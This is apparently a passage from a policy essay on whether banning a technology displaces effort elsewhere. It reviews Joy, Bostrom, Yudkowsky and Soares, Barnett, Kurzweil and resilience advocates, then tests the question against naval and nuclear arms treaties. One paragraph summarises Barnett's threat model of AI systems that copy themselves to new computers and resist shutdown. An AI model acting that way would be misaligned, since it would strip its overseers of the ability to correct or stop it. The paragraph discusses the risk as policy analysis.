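Joy rejected the idea of relying on defences. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones, but Joy replied that it might malfunction and attack living things. He thought shields against engineered germs and robots would take too long to build and have side effects as dangerous as the threats. He concluded that the remaining option was to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which later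 treaties on biological and chemical weapons extended to other countries.

Joy didn't say exactly which research should stop. He approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, if scientists took proper care, so he wasn't calling for an end to genetic engineering.

What a ban covers also affects enforcement. Joy observed that a ban is harder to verify when the banned work resembles legal work. An inspector enforcing a ban on a certain machine only has to find one, but if the treaty bans only some of the experiments scientists can run on the machine, the inspector has to work out what they used it for. A broader ban is easier to check, but it stops more harmless research.

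### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what people would need to survive any invention, including an unforeseen one. He hypothesises that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless governments acquire far greater powers. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

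Nick Bostrom imagines that in the 1930s physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The US government might have banned research in nuclear physics, but it couldn't have explained the ban without giving away the secret. Physicists who lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed it. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. The government could also have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs.

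In this story even a very broad ban fails, and the only protection left is to stop people from using what they know. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. Among 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed.

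Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk from this kind of invention by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the invention would be. Suppose, for example, that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then prevent the devastation in only about 5% of cases.

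Bostrom concludes that general protection requires two new capacities. Preventive policing would let a state stop almost anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Global governance would let the world settle its most serious disputes and stop states from preparing such an act. Which capacity matters most depends on the danger.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
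| Individuals can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | Nuclear weapons in a world where a first strike is safe | Global governance that can disarm states |
| Many people each do a little damage | Emissions in a world with a more sensitive climate | Global governance that makes every state enforce limits |

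Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI systems look for suspicious activity, and officers review what the systems flag. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. Every state would have to take part, because an attacker could work from any country that refused.

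Bostrom doesn't want to ban technology in general. That would require ending almost all inventive activity, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. Laser enrichment might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper, but it could also let a state make bomb material in a smaller plant.

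Bostrom thinks scientists could safely continue most other research if there were effective policing and global governance. His answer to displacement is therefore closer to regulating uses than to a comprehensive ban. People could invent almost anything, but near-perfect enforcement would stop them from using it to cause a catastrophe.

### Halting frontier AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a more conventional ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone, including its builders. If they are right, everyone would have to obey the ban, and no country could gain by breaking it, although its leaders might believe otherwise.

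An online supplement to the book, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, describes how a ban on frontier AI, the most capable systems, could have little effect on ordinary people. ChatGPT would remain available but "wouldn't change quite so often". The self-driving car industry could continue. Researchers could develop AI for medicine, as long as they had adequate oversight and avoided systems with dangerously general abilities.

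Better inspection would let more harmless work continue under a ban. If inspectors can tell whether a company is using its chips to run an existing system or to develop a more powerful one, the company can keep the chips running. If they can't, the government may have to shut down harmless work as well.

This proposal would block every route to superintelligence but allow other technologies, and the supplement recommends speeding some of them up. The supplement suggests building more nuclear power plants and letting biochemists do more experiments, though not on deadly viruses. It also criticises American regulation of medicines, housing and nuclear energy as excessive.

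Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept a lot of displacement. If superintelligence would kill everyone, almost any other field is a safer place for the same engineers and money. But the exception for medicine would need careful limits. An AI system that helps design a treatment may also help design a pathogen, and companies that could no longer build general systems would have more reason to invest in systems for biology.

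### Why limits on chips may have to cover research

In August 2026, Barnett explained why a ban that begins with computing power may have to expand. A cap on training runs works only if training a dangerous model requires large groups of chips that inspectors can monitor, and if any model developers can train under the cap is harmless. Research can undermine both conditions. Besides the better algorithms discussed earlier, new methods of distributed training let developers combine many small groups of chips, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

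Governments could respond by lowering the cap and monitoring smaller groups of chips. But each reduction would subject more people to inspection, and if one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, limits on computing power would probably become unworkable. Barnett therefore thinks some restrictions on research would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Ideally, these restrictions would cover only work that makes AI more capable in general.

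These restrictions would also be difficult to enforce. Inspectors could track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but a researcher might move to a country that refuses to cooperate. And if AI systems learn to do the research, rules for human researchers will achieve much less.

Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. He includes any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or do either if modified. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. If eight chips were enough, the 10,000 that trained the model could run copies of it at 1,250 separate sites.

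Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem, because its owner couldn't prove to other states that no copy remained. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions. The largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor AI models being run as well as developed, including on small groups of chips.

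A comprehensive ban on AI could therefore grow in stages, from chips to algorithms, then to distributed training and perhaps to the use of finished models. Each stage would cover what the previous one missed. Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production in a few places and learn more about what AI companies are doing, so that a halt remains possible, but he doesn't recommend imposing the full ban now. He considers these steps relatively cheap, and thinks waiting is risky because a halt could become impossible before anyone realises it.

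### Surveillance and concentrated power

Bostrom lists several dangers in the powers he describes. A dictator could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to punish unusual ways of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might have no other country in which to try something better. The economist Robin Hanson has raised a similar worry about the loss of competition between political systems. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at *Vox*, objected that universal surveillance wouldn't stop police from enforcing laws selectively or governments from criminalising legitimate behaviour.

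Surveillance could also move danger from individuals to states. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations effectively. A state with even more control at home might be better at preventing terrorism but also more dangerous to its neighbours.

Bostrom replies that he is giving one reason for these powers, not an overall verdict. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which criticises his case for surveillance, accepts that his claim is limited in this way. Bostrom suggests that designers could reduce abuse by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of the system and by hiding information that officials don't need. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic.

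That last reply is speculative. The careful project might equally provide the cameras and trained staff for a later government that drops the safeguards. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is risky. His argument is persuasive only if inventions of this kind are likely and governments wouldn't have time to build the system after discovering one.

Supporters of an AI ban can answer that most people don't own dozens of advanced AI chips, so inspectors could concentrate on data centres and leave homes alone. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He also suggests that checking satellite images, power supplies and sales records could sometimes replace physical inspections.

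This answer is convincing only while dangerous AI requires a large data centre. Restricting research would keep that true for longer, but it would put scientists under supervision.

An AI ban could also concentrate power even without surveillance of the public. Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent computing power from large data centres instead. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, but a few companies would have more control over who can use advanced AI. Barnett also expects a ban to need credible threats against violators, including military force in extreme cases. The most powerful states would then be enforcing rules on everyone else.

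### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears about self-replicating technology but disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that a government couldn't close down nanotechnology like a single project, because it came from many separate efforts to make things smaller, in many industries and for many purposes. He also thought that the benefits of a broad field couldn't be separated from its dangers, so stopping biotechnology would mean telling cancer patients that new treatments had been cancelled.

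Kurzweil predicted that a broad ban would drive work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". If law-abiding scientists left the field, they would stop developing defences.

The earlier calculation can show how much more harmful secrecy would have to make the remaining work to cancel out a ban's benefit. Suppose a ban covers 100 units of effort that each do 2 units of harm, and 10 of them continue in secret. If secrecy makes each of those 10 units ten times as harmful, total harm stays at 200 units. If secrecy only doubles their harm, the total falls to 40.

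Kurzweil's warning applies better to work that a small group can do with ordinary equipment than to technologies that need rare or conspicuous equipment. A secret laboratory might grow a pathogen in a few rooms, but hiding 10,000 AI chips and their power supply is much harder.

As an alternative, Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, asking researchers not to develop machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Machines that need special factory conditions would remain legal. He also supported banning machines that carry their own instructions for copying themselves. In the "Broadcast Architecture" design, a machine must get those instructions from a secure central server, so its operators can withhold them to stop it from multiplying.

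These are still selective bans, but Kurzweil chose them so that the legal substitute would lack the dangerous feature, which is the condition under which steering seems most reliable. They have the weakness Joy identified in narrow rules. A laboratory working on permitted machines would have most of the equipment and knowledge needed for prohibited ones, and an inspector might struggle to tell which it was building.

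Kurzweil wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance as well as restraint by researchers, so his proposal still involves a conflict between safety and privacy. As evidence that defences can work, he pointed to computer viruses, which he estimated did damage worth less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks. He expected people to respond much more vigorously to a threat that could kill.

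The comparison with antivirus software is only partly reassuring. Engineers improved that software by studying one attack after another, and most of those attacks did limited damage. People can't learn this way if the first failure kills millions, so a stronger response would help only if it came before the first attack.

### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want to prepare society for advanced AI instead of banning it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will largely set the pace at which it transforms society. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but patients won't benefit until clinical trials show that the drugs are safe. They would ask how to make trials faster while still establishing safety.

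They recommend a range of defences against AI risks and call resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, the most neglected. A hospital with offline backups, for example, can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, whoever carried it out and whichever AI system helped. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond restricting who has them.

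Narayanan and Kapoor had already set out much of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet. A later Knight Institute essay from the same project, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls efforts to prevent the spread of AI brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. Resilience spreads defences across society, so one failure does less damage.

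Resilience has a clear advantage when effort can move between technologies. The people writing a ban have to anticipate the substitute, but a general defence may work against both technologies. The table extends the earlier example, in which the banned technology does 2 units of harm per unit of effort and the substitute does 3. In the table, resilience halves the harm from either, an assumption made purely for illustration.

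| Policy | Total harm if the ban moves 40% of effort | Total harm if it moves 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 200 |
| Selective ban | 120 | 270 |
| Resilience | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 60 | 135 |

With these numbers, resilience reduces harm no matter how much effort a ban would shift to the substitute. Adding a ban reduces harm further if little effort shifts, but increases it if most does. Resilience also limits the damage from a mistaken ban, because it reduces the harm from the substitute.

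But defences depend on the same slow institutions that Kapoor and colleagues expect to delay the effects of AI. A hospital needs a budget, staff and official approval to replace vulnerable software, while a criminal can download a new tool to attack it without any of these. If institutions adapt slowly, attackers may benefit from AI years before defenders do. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions partly for this reason, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

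Their approach also differs from simply regulating uses. They criticise some restrictions on use, including bans on AI-assisted legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Rules against harmful uses can protect people, but one that protects only an existing profession may deny the public a useful service.

### When possession is the danger

Use-based regulation rests on the assumptions that people can possess a technology safely until they decide to misuse it, and that the law can deter or stop that misuse. These assumptions are reasonable for most technologies. Millions of people own cars, for example, and governments punish dangerous driving instead of banning cars.

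Regulating uses fails in Bostrom's example of the easily made nuclear bomb. Destroying a city is already illegal everywhere, and the people he worries about don't fear punishment, so governments would have to stop them from obtaining the bomb or catch them before they used it. Possession can also be dangerous between states that don't want war. If either can disarm the other by striking first, each may attack for fear that the other is about to.

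A highly capable AI system might also cause harm without anyone choosing to misuse it. Barnett describes systems that could copy themselves to new computers and resist attempts to shut them down. A law can punish the person who released such a system, but that wouldn't remove the copies. He cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he doubts that even these measures would be sure to work.

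Supporters of resilience can answer that bans won't prevent such a system from appearing either. If capable models will spread whatever governments do, defences are necessary even if incomplete. Barnett would agree that a dangerous model may be impossible to control after its release, but he takes this as a reason to prevent anyone from training one.

They also disagree about how soon this could matter. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones such as research. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself and become able to do things people assume it can't. Slow institutions would then give people little protection, because AI might find ways around them.

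Biosecurity planners combine resilience with controls on possession. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers detection, response and recovery, but it also devotes a chapter to prevention, including laboratory regulation and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop a customer from buying the parts of a dangerous pathogen. Bostrom similarly suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers wouldn't need their own machines. Both measures restrict what people can obtain before they have done any harm, without banning biology.

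### Three questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between these views is about three questions of fact. When a government bans one technology, does effort move elsewhere or mostly stop? Is the substitute worse than the banned technology? And do broader bans hold, or do people evade them and governments abandon them?

| View | Does effort move? | Is the substitute worse? | Do broader bans hold? |
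|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of selective bans | Yes, because the rivalry continues | It can be, especially if it is harder to inspect | Rarely, while rivals distrust each other |
| Supporters of steering | Yes, and governments can guide it | No, if governments choose well | Rarely, because too many people must cooperate |
| Supporters of halting frontier AI | Yes, so the ban must cover every route to superintelligence | Other routes to superintelligence are just as bad, but other fields are safer | Yes, if governments act before chips and algorithms spread too far |
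| Kurzweil | Yes, it moves underground | Yes, because less responsible people take over | No |
| Supporters of resilience | Probably, since capable AI will stay widely available | This matters less if defences work against both | Not reliably, because they depend on one chokepoint |

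## Does effort move? Arms treaties that limited one kind of weapon

Many arms treaties have limited one kind of weapon without restricting close alternatives. They are useful for testing whether limits shift effort elsewhere, because the states that signed them usually remained rivals and kept their engineers, shipyards and laboratories.

A state that builds a weapon after signing a treaty might have built it anyway. Suppose a navy has 10 cruisers when a treaty caps its battleships but not its cruisers, and 30 cruisers ten years later. If it would have had 25 without the treaty, only 5 of the 20 new cruisers represent effort displaced by the treaty.

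Nobody can observe the navy that would have existed without the treaty, so the best clues are whether a state had started work on other weapons before it signed, and what it did with the money it saved.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States was planning a fleet larger than Britain's. Japan wanted eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships but usually had thinner armour. Britain had previously outbuilt its rivals, but Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an essay on a naval history blog, describes it as nearly bankrupt by then. In November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all the main naval powers immediately stop building battleships and battlecruisers.

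The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the total tonnage of each signatory's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. The text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), published in Foreign Relations of the United States.

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
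| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship limits for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70% of American strength but accepted 60% in exchange for a ban on new bases and fortifications in most of the western Pacific. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The powers also agreed to stop building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The United States could finish two battleships, and Britain could build two.

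The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty let navies build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they wanted, as long as each weighed no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. U.S. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had proposed limits on every kind of ship, but Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to protect its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted. Britain tried to ban submarines, but other countries objected, France most strongly.

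All five powers then built cruisers with guns of about 8 inches. The negotiators had based the limit on Britain's Hawkins class, and navies soon treated the limit as the standard design. Between 1922 and the Second World War, the United States built 18 of these heavy cruisers, Britain 15 (including two for Australia), Japan 12, and France and Italy 7 each.

Some of the banned capital ships became aircraft carriers. The treaty let each power convert two hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap, "in order to effect economy". The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. American designers couldn't make an effective carrier from their hulls within the special limit of 33,000 tons, so they claimed another 3,000 tons under a rule that let navies protect their older ships against air and submarine attack.

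### Closing the cruiser gap

The three largest navies tried and failed to agree on limits for ships smaller than battleships at Geneva in 1927. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) recounts that the United States wanted to apply the battleship ratios to these ships and cap its cruisers at around 250,000 tons in total. Britain wanted at least twice that tonnage, but proposed limiting most cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns so that it could afford enough of them. Japan again asked for a higher ratio.

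By 1930 the Depression had strained government finances, and the three naval powers reached a compromise in London. They extended the pause in battleship building by five years, limited each navy to 52,700 tons of submarines, and restricted cruisers.

| Navy | Heavy cruisers | Light cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 15 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 12 | 100,450 |

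By the time the treaty limited heavy cruisers, Britain and Japan had already built or started as many as it allowed. France and Italy refused to sign that part.

Light cruisers were limited to 6.1-inch guns but could still weigh 10,000 tons. The United States and Japan therefore built large light cruisers with fifteen guns each. Japan designed its Mogami class so that it could replace the guns with 8-inch ones, and replaced them shortly before the war. Closing one loophole had shifted some of the building to another, although the total tonnage of the new ships was limited.

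The system collapsed in 1936. Japan left the next round of talks when Britain and the United States refused to change the ratios, and the limits on total tonnage ended. The remaining powers agreed to cap new cruisers at 8,000 tons, but allowed one another to exceed the limits if a state outside the agreement did so.

### The battleships that nobody built

When the Washington conference opened, the United States was building 15 capital ships totaling a planned 618,000 tons. It finished two as battleships, converted two to carriers and scrapped the other 11, which would have weighed about 466,000 tons. The 18 heavy cruisers the United States later built weighed at most 180,000 tons by the treaty's measure. Even if the treaty caused the United States to build all of them, they replaced at most about 39% of the scrapped tonnage.

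This estimate of the displaced share is rough. Counting light cruisers, submarines and later carriers would raise it, but the United States would have built some ships of each type, including heavy cruisers, even without a treaty.

Not all of the savings went to other warships, either. The US Navy's spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to about $333 million in 1923, and was still below $400 million in 1930. Some of this fall would have happened anyway as the country recovered from the war. But Brito and Intriligator's model predicts a large shift only if the military keeps its budget, so it doesn't predict one here.

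The fleets would probably not have been much larger without the treaties, according to Naval Gazing, because American and British voters and politicians wouldn't have tolerated another naval race. If that is right, the treaty prevented fewer battleships than the list of scrapped ships suggests, and there was less effort for it to shift to other weapons. The limits may even have helped the two navies during the Depression by giving them a target they could ask their governments to fund.

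The treaty seems to have changed the design of cruisers more than their number. Britain wanted 70 cruisers before it signed, and its proposal at Geneva shows that it would have preferred small ones. But once its rivals were building cruisers as large as the treaty allowed, a navy with smaller ones risked being outgunned, so the limit meant to restrain cruisers became the size that everyone built.

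The converted carriers are the clearest example of displacement, because shipyards built them from hulls they could no longer finish as capital ships under the treaty. But Britain, Japan and the United States were already experimenting with carriers, and would probably have built more as aircraft improved. The treaty made the first large carriers cheaper and led navies to build them sooner.

Japan, Italy and Germany also cheated by building ships heavier than they declared. Naval Gazing argues that the limits still constrained them, because a navy can hide an extra 2,000 tons on a 10,000-ton cruiser more easily than a ship twice the size. The limit on each ship therefore still had some value to the navies that obeyed it, even though others broke it.

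### Versailles and the V-2 rocket

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919 after losing the First World War, is often cited as a ban that led to a worse weapon. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and fewer than 300 field guns and howitzers, and prohibited tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. It didn't mention rockets, and Germany began firing V-2 rockets at London in 1944, which makes it look as if the treaty had pushed the army towards them.

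There is some evidence that limiting one kind of weapon shifts effort to others. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter in a British official history of the Second World War, the German army's Ordnance Branch became interested in large rockets about ten years after the First World War, hoping they would help make up for a shortage of artillery that the treaty had created. A few years before the First World War, when they were free to choose, German arms manufacturers had tested a Swedish rocket with a range of about 4,000 yards and rejected it in favour of ordinary mortars.

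But the Ordnance Branch also wanted to get ahead of foreign armies in a new field. Colonel Becker, the head of its ballistics section, recommended developing long-range rockets "in the first place as gas weapons". The treaty prohibited poison gas too, so Becker wasn't simply looking for a legal replacement for artillery.

Germany broke the treaty in many other areas. It secretly trained tank crews and military pilots in the Soviet Union, and according to Naval Gazing, every German government violated the naval limits to some extent. A government willing to break the rules had less need to look for gaps in them. The treaty could still have encouraged work on rockets, because a few experiments are easier to hide than hundreds of heavy guns. But in that case, rockets would have been attractive as much because they were easy to hide as because they were legal.

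The timing is stronger evidence against the popular story. In 1932 Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge, had three technicians and five mechanics working on liquid-fuel rockets and one technician on solid-fuel rockets. Two of their rockets rose nearly one and a half miles in December 1934. Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in March 1935, and the army did not plan the weapon that became the V-2 until 1936. By then Dornberger had more than 100 staff at one testing ground, and the army and air force were planning a much larger site at Peenemünde.

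The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942. By then, Germany had been free of the treaty for most of the programme and could have spent the money on guns. It kept paying for rockets because they could fly farther than shells, and fighters could not intercept them as they could bombers. Hitler's interest varied, and grew in 1943 as he looked for an answer to Allied bombing.

Rocket science was also advancing in places where the treaty did not apply. The American physicist Robert Goddard launched a liquid-fuel rocket in 1926. Hermann Oberth, an engineer from Romania, published a book on space travel in 1929. According to a source that the official history considers well informed, this book first interested the German army in large rockets. During the war Germany developed a second long-range weapon, the V-1 flying bomb, a small pilotless aircraft. It first flew from a ground ramp in December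 1942, long after any shortage of guns caused by Versailles had ended.

The treaty probably gave the army one of several reasons to start a small research programme. That early start may have mattered, since Dornberger's team needed about twelve years to produce a working missile. But this is far from enough to conclude that a treaty on artillery caused the V-2.

### SALT I and missiles with several warheads

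The United States and the Soviet Union signed the two SALT I agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles, and later to 100. The Interim Agreement froze the number of silos for long-range missiles and capped the number of launch tubes on submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists the ceilings.

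| Launchers and submarines | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The two countries then had 656 and 740 submarine tubes, and could add more only by removing older launchers. Neither side could make its silos significantly larger. But the Interim Agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, so each side could add warheads to the missiles it already had.

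The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, made this possible. A missile with MIRVs releases several warheads that can each hit a different target. During the 1970s the United States put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles.

The United States had 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes when it signed. With one warhead on every missile, they would have held 1,710 warheads. By a rough calculation, with MIRVs on the missiles just mentioned and one warhead on each of the others, they held about 7,270. The missile force could therefore deliver more than four times as many warheads without any additional launchers. The Soviet Union later deployed its own MIRVs.

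SALT I permitted American MIRVs but can't have caused the decision to build them, even though the case looks like displacement. The United States first tested missiles with MIRVs in 1968 and put them into service in 1970, two years before the agreement. When SALT I was signed, the country already had the technology, the factories and a plan to use them.

The 1972 treaty on missile defences removed one of the original reasons for MIRVs, which was to overwhelm defences with more warheads than their interceptors could stop. Neither side could now build a large defence, yet both continued to deploy MIRVs because they also wanted to hit more targets and didn't want to fall behind.

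SALT I may have had more effect on the Soviet Union, which began testing its MIRVs in 1973. A state that can't build more silos can still add warheads to each missile, so a cap on launchers makes MIRVs more attractive. But Soviet leaders had a strong reason to copy the American weapon even without the agreement. Its most likely effect was to make them adopt MIRVs somewhat faster or more widely, though nobody can say by how much.

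The cap on launchers also prevented some warheads from being built. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have built another 100 silos and later put a four-warhead missile in each, the cap prevented 400 warheads, compared with 100 if each missile had carried only one. Counting only the growth in warheads after 1972 leaves out the warheads the cap prevented.

Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, credits the agreements of the 1970s with easing the pressure to build more weapons, but notes that they didn't restrain the number of deployed warheads. Treaties signed in the 1980s and after the Cold War closed much of that gap by requiring large cuts in deployed weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, puts the world's stockpile at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and roughly 12,000 today.

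Better treaty drafting alone doesn't explain those cuts. Woolf points out that relations between the two countries had improved, and that both had decided they could meet their needs with fewer weapons. This supports Hedley Bull's view that political tensions matter more than the details of a limit. While their rivalry was intense, the two sides did not limit the weapon they most wanted to build, but they agreed to count it once they wanted it less.

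### What New START left uncounted

New START, which came into force in 2011, was the last treaty to limit the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. The limit on total launchers was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve that it could quickly deploy.

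The treaty left out several kinds of weapon:

- It didn't count warheads in storage, and it counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons the aircraft could carry.
- It didn't cover non-strategic nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and which armies might use on or near a battlefield. The Atlantic Council (2026) describes Russia's advantage in these as roughly ten to one.
- Missile defences remained open too, as *The New START Treaty*, by the Congressional Research Service, points out.
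- Its limits didn't include some entirely new ways of delivering a warhead over long distances.

In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was developing several new weapons. The treaty didn't cover two of them, a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. It did cover others, including a new heavy missile and a hypersonic glide vehicle launched on an existing type of missile. The Atlantic Council calls Russia's development of the systems outside the treaty "circumvention" of its limits, but accepts that they didn't violate it.

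Russia may have built these weapons to get around the treaty limits, but it may also have been responding to American missile defences. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia feared that better American defences might one day stop its missiles. *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, by the Congressional Research Service, reports that some people see the new weapons as a bid for superiority over the United States, while others see them as a response to those defences. A cruise missile with almost unlimited range, or an underwater drone, could avoid defences designed to stop ballistic missiles.

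Russia's launcher numbers make the second explanation more plausible, that its new systems were attractive because of what they could do and not mainly because no treaty counted them. *Current status*, by the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, estimates that in January 2026 Russia had about 1,530 warheads on 575 deployed launchers. That was close to the treaty's warhead limit but 125 below its launcher limit. If Russia had only wanted more ways to deliver its warheads, it could have built more ordinary missiles without breaking the treaty.

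On this view, the new weapons were partly a response to the end of one treaty rather than a way around another. They have also been hard to build. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, describes Burevestnik as a troubled programme. After several failures, Russia claimed a successful flight of over 14,000 kilometres in 2025.

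Non-strategic weapons are a better test, because Russia already knew how to make them and faced no limit on them. In 2020 the United States predicted that Russia's stock of them would increase significantly. SIPRI reported that this increase had still not happened by June 2026. A more recent Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, cites estimates from 1,477 warheads to "up to 2,000". It also quotes the US State Department's 2026 finding that there was no sign yet of a large overall increase.

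The largest category of weapons that New START left unrestricted didn't grow much while the treaty was in force. Russia has refused to negotiate limits on these weapons and says it needs them to offset the stronger conventional forces of the United States and NATO. That was a reason to keep them regardless of the treaty's limits on long-range missiles. A country may not build more of an unrestricted weapon if it already has as many as it wants.

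### After the limits ended

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind. American officials still judged that Russia did not go far above the treaty's limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year, without inspections. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists found no formal reply before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

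If New START mainly pushed effort into other weapons, its end should draw some of that effort back to the weapons it limited. If it also kept total forces down, the arsenals should grow. That growth could be quick, because the United States and Russia both have spare warheads and missiles with room for more of them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each country could add.

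| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

This unused capacity is an overhang, but neither country could fill all of it at once. American crews could load some bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to submarines would take many months, and refilling empty silos would take several years. If both sides loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. The federation thinks this is highly unlikely, partly because fully loading every missile on a submarine gives commanders fewer options.

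Most of this spare capacity is left over from larger arsenals, or comes from missiles that both countries designed to carry more warheads than the treaty allowed. The treaty didn't create it by pushing money into another field. The treaty kept this capacity out of use, which is evidence that a limit with many gaps can still restrain the weapons it covers.

Neither the United States nor Russia had made a dramatic change by the middle of 2026. SIPRI expects both to deploy more warheads in the years ahead, Russia mainly by putting more on each missile. In July, Woolf wrote that the two countries had no binding limits and were not negotiating new ones. SIPRI also cites an estimate that Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence system, will cost $1.2 trillion. New START would have allowed Golden Dome too, so the treaty's expiry can't be the cause.

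China was never bound by the American and Russian limits. SIPRI estimates that it has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. No Russian or American money or staff moved to China, so this isn't displacement in the usual sense, but China's buildup makes new limits harder to agree on. Some American officials argue that a treaty with Russia alone ignores the Chinese arsenal, while China has long said that the two larger powers should make deep cuts first.

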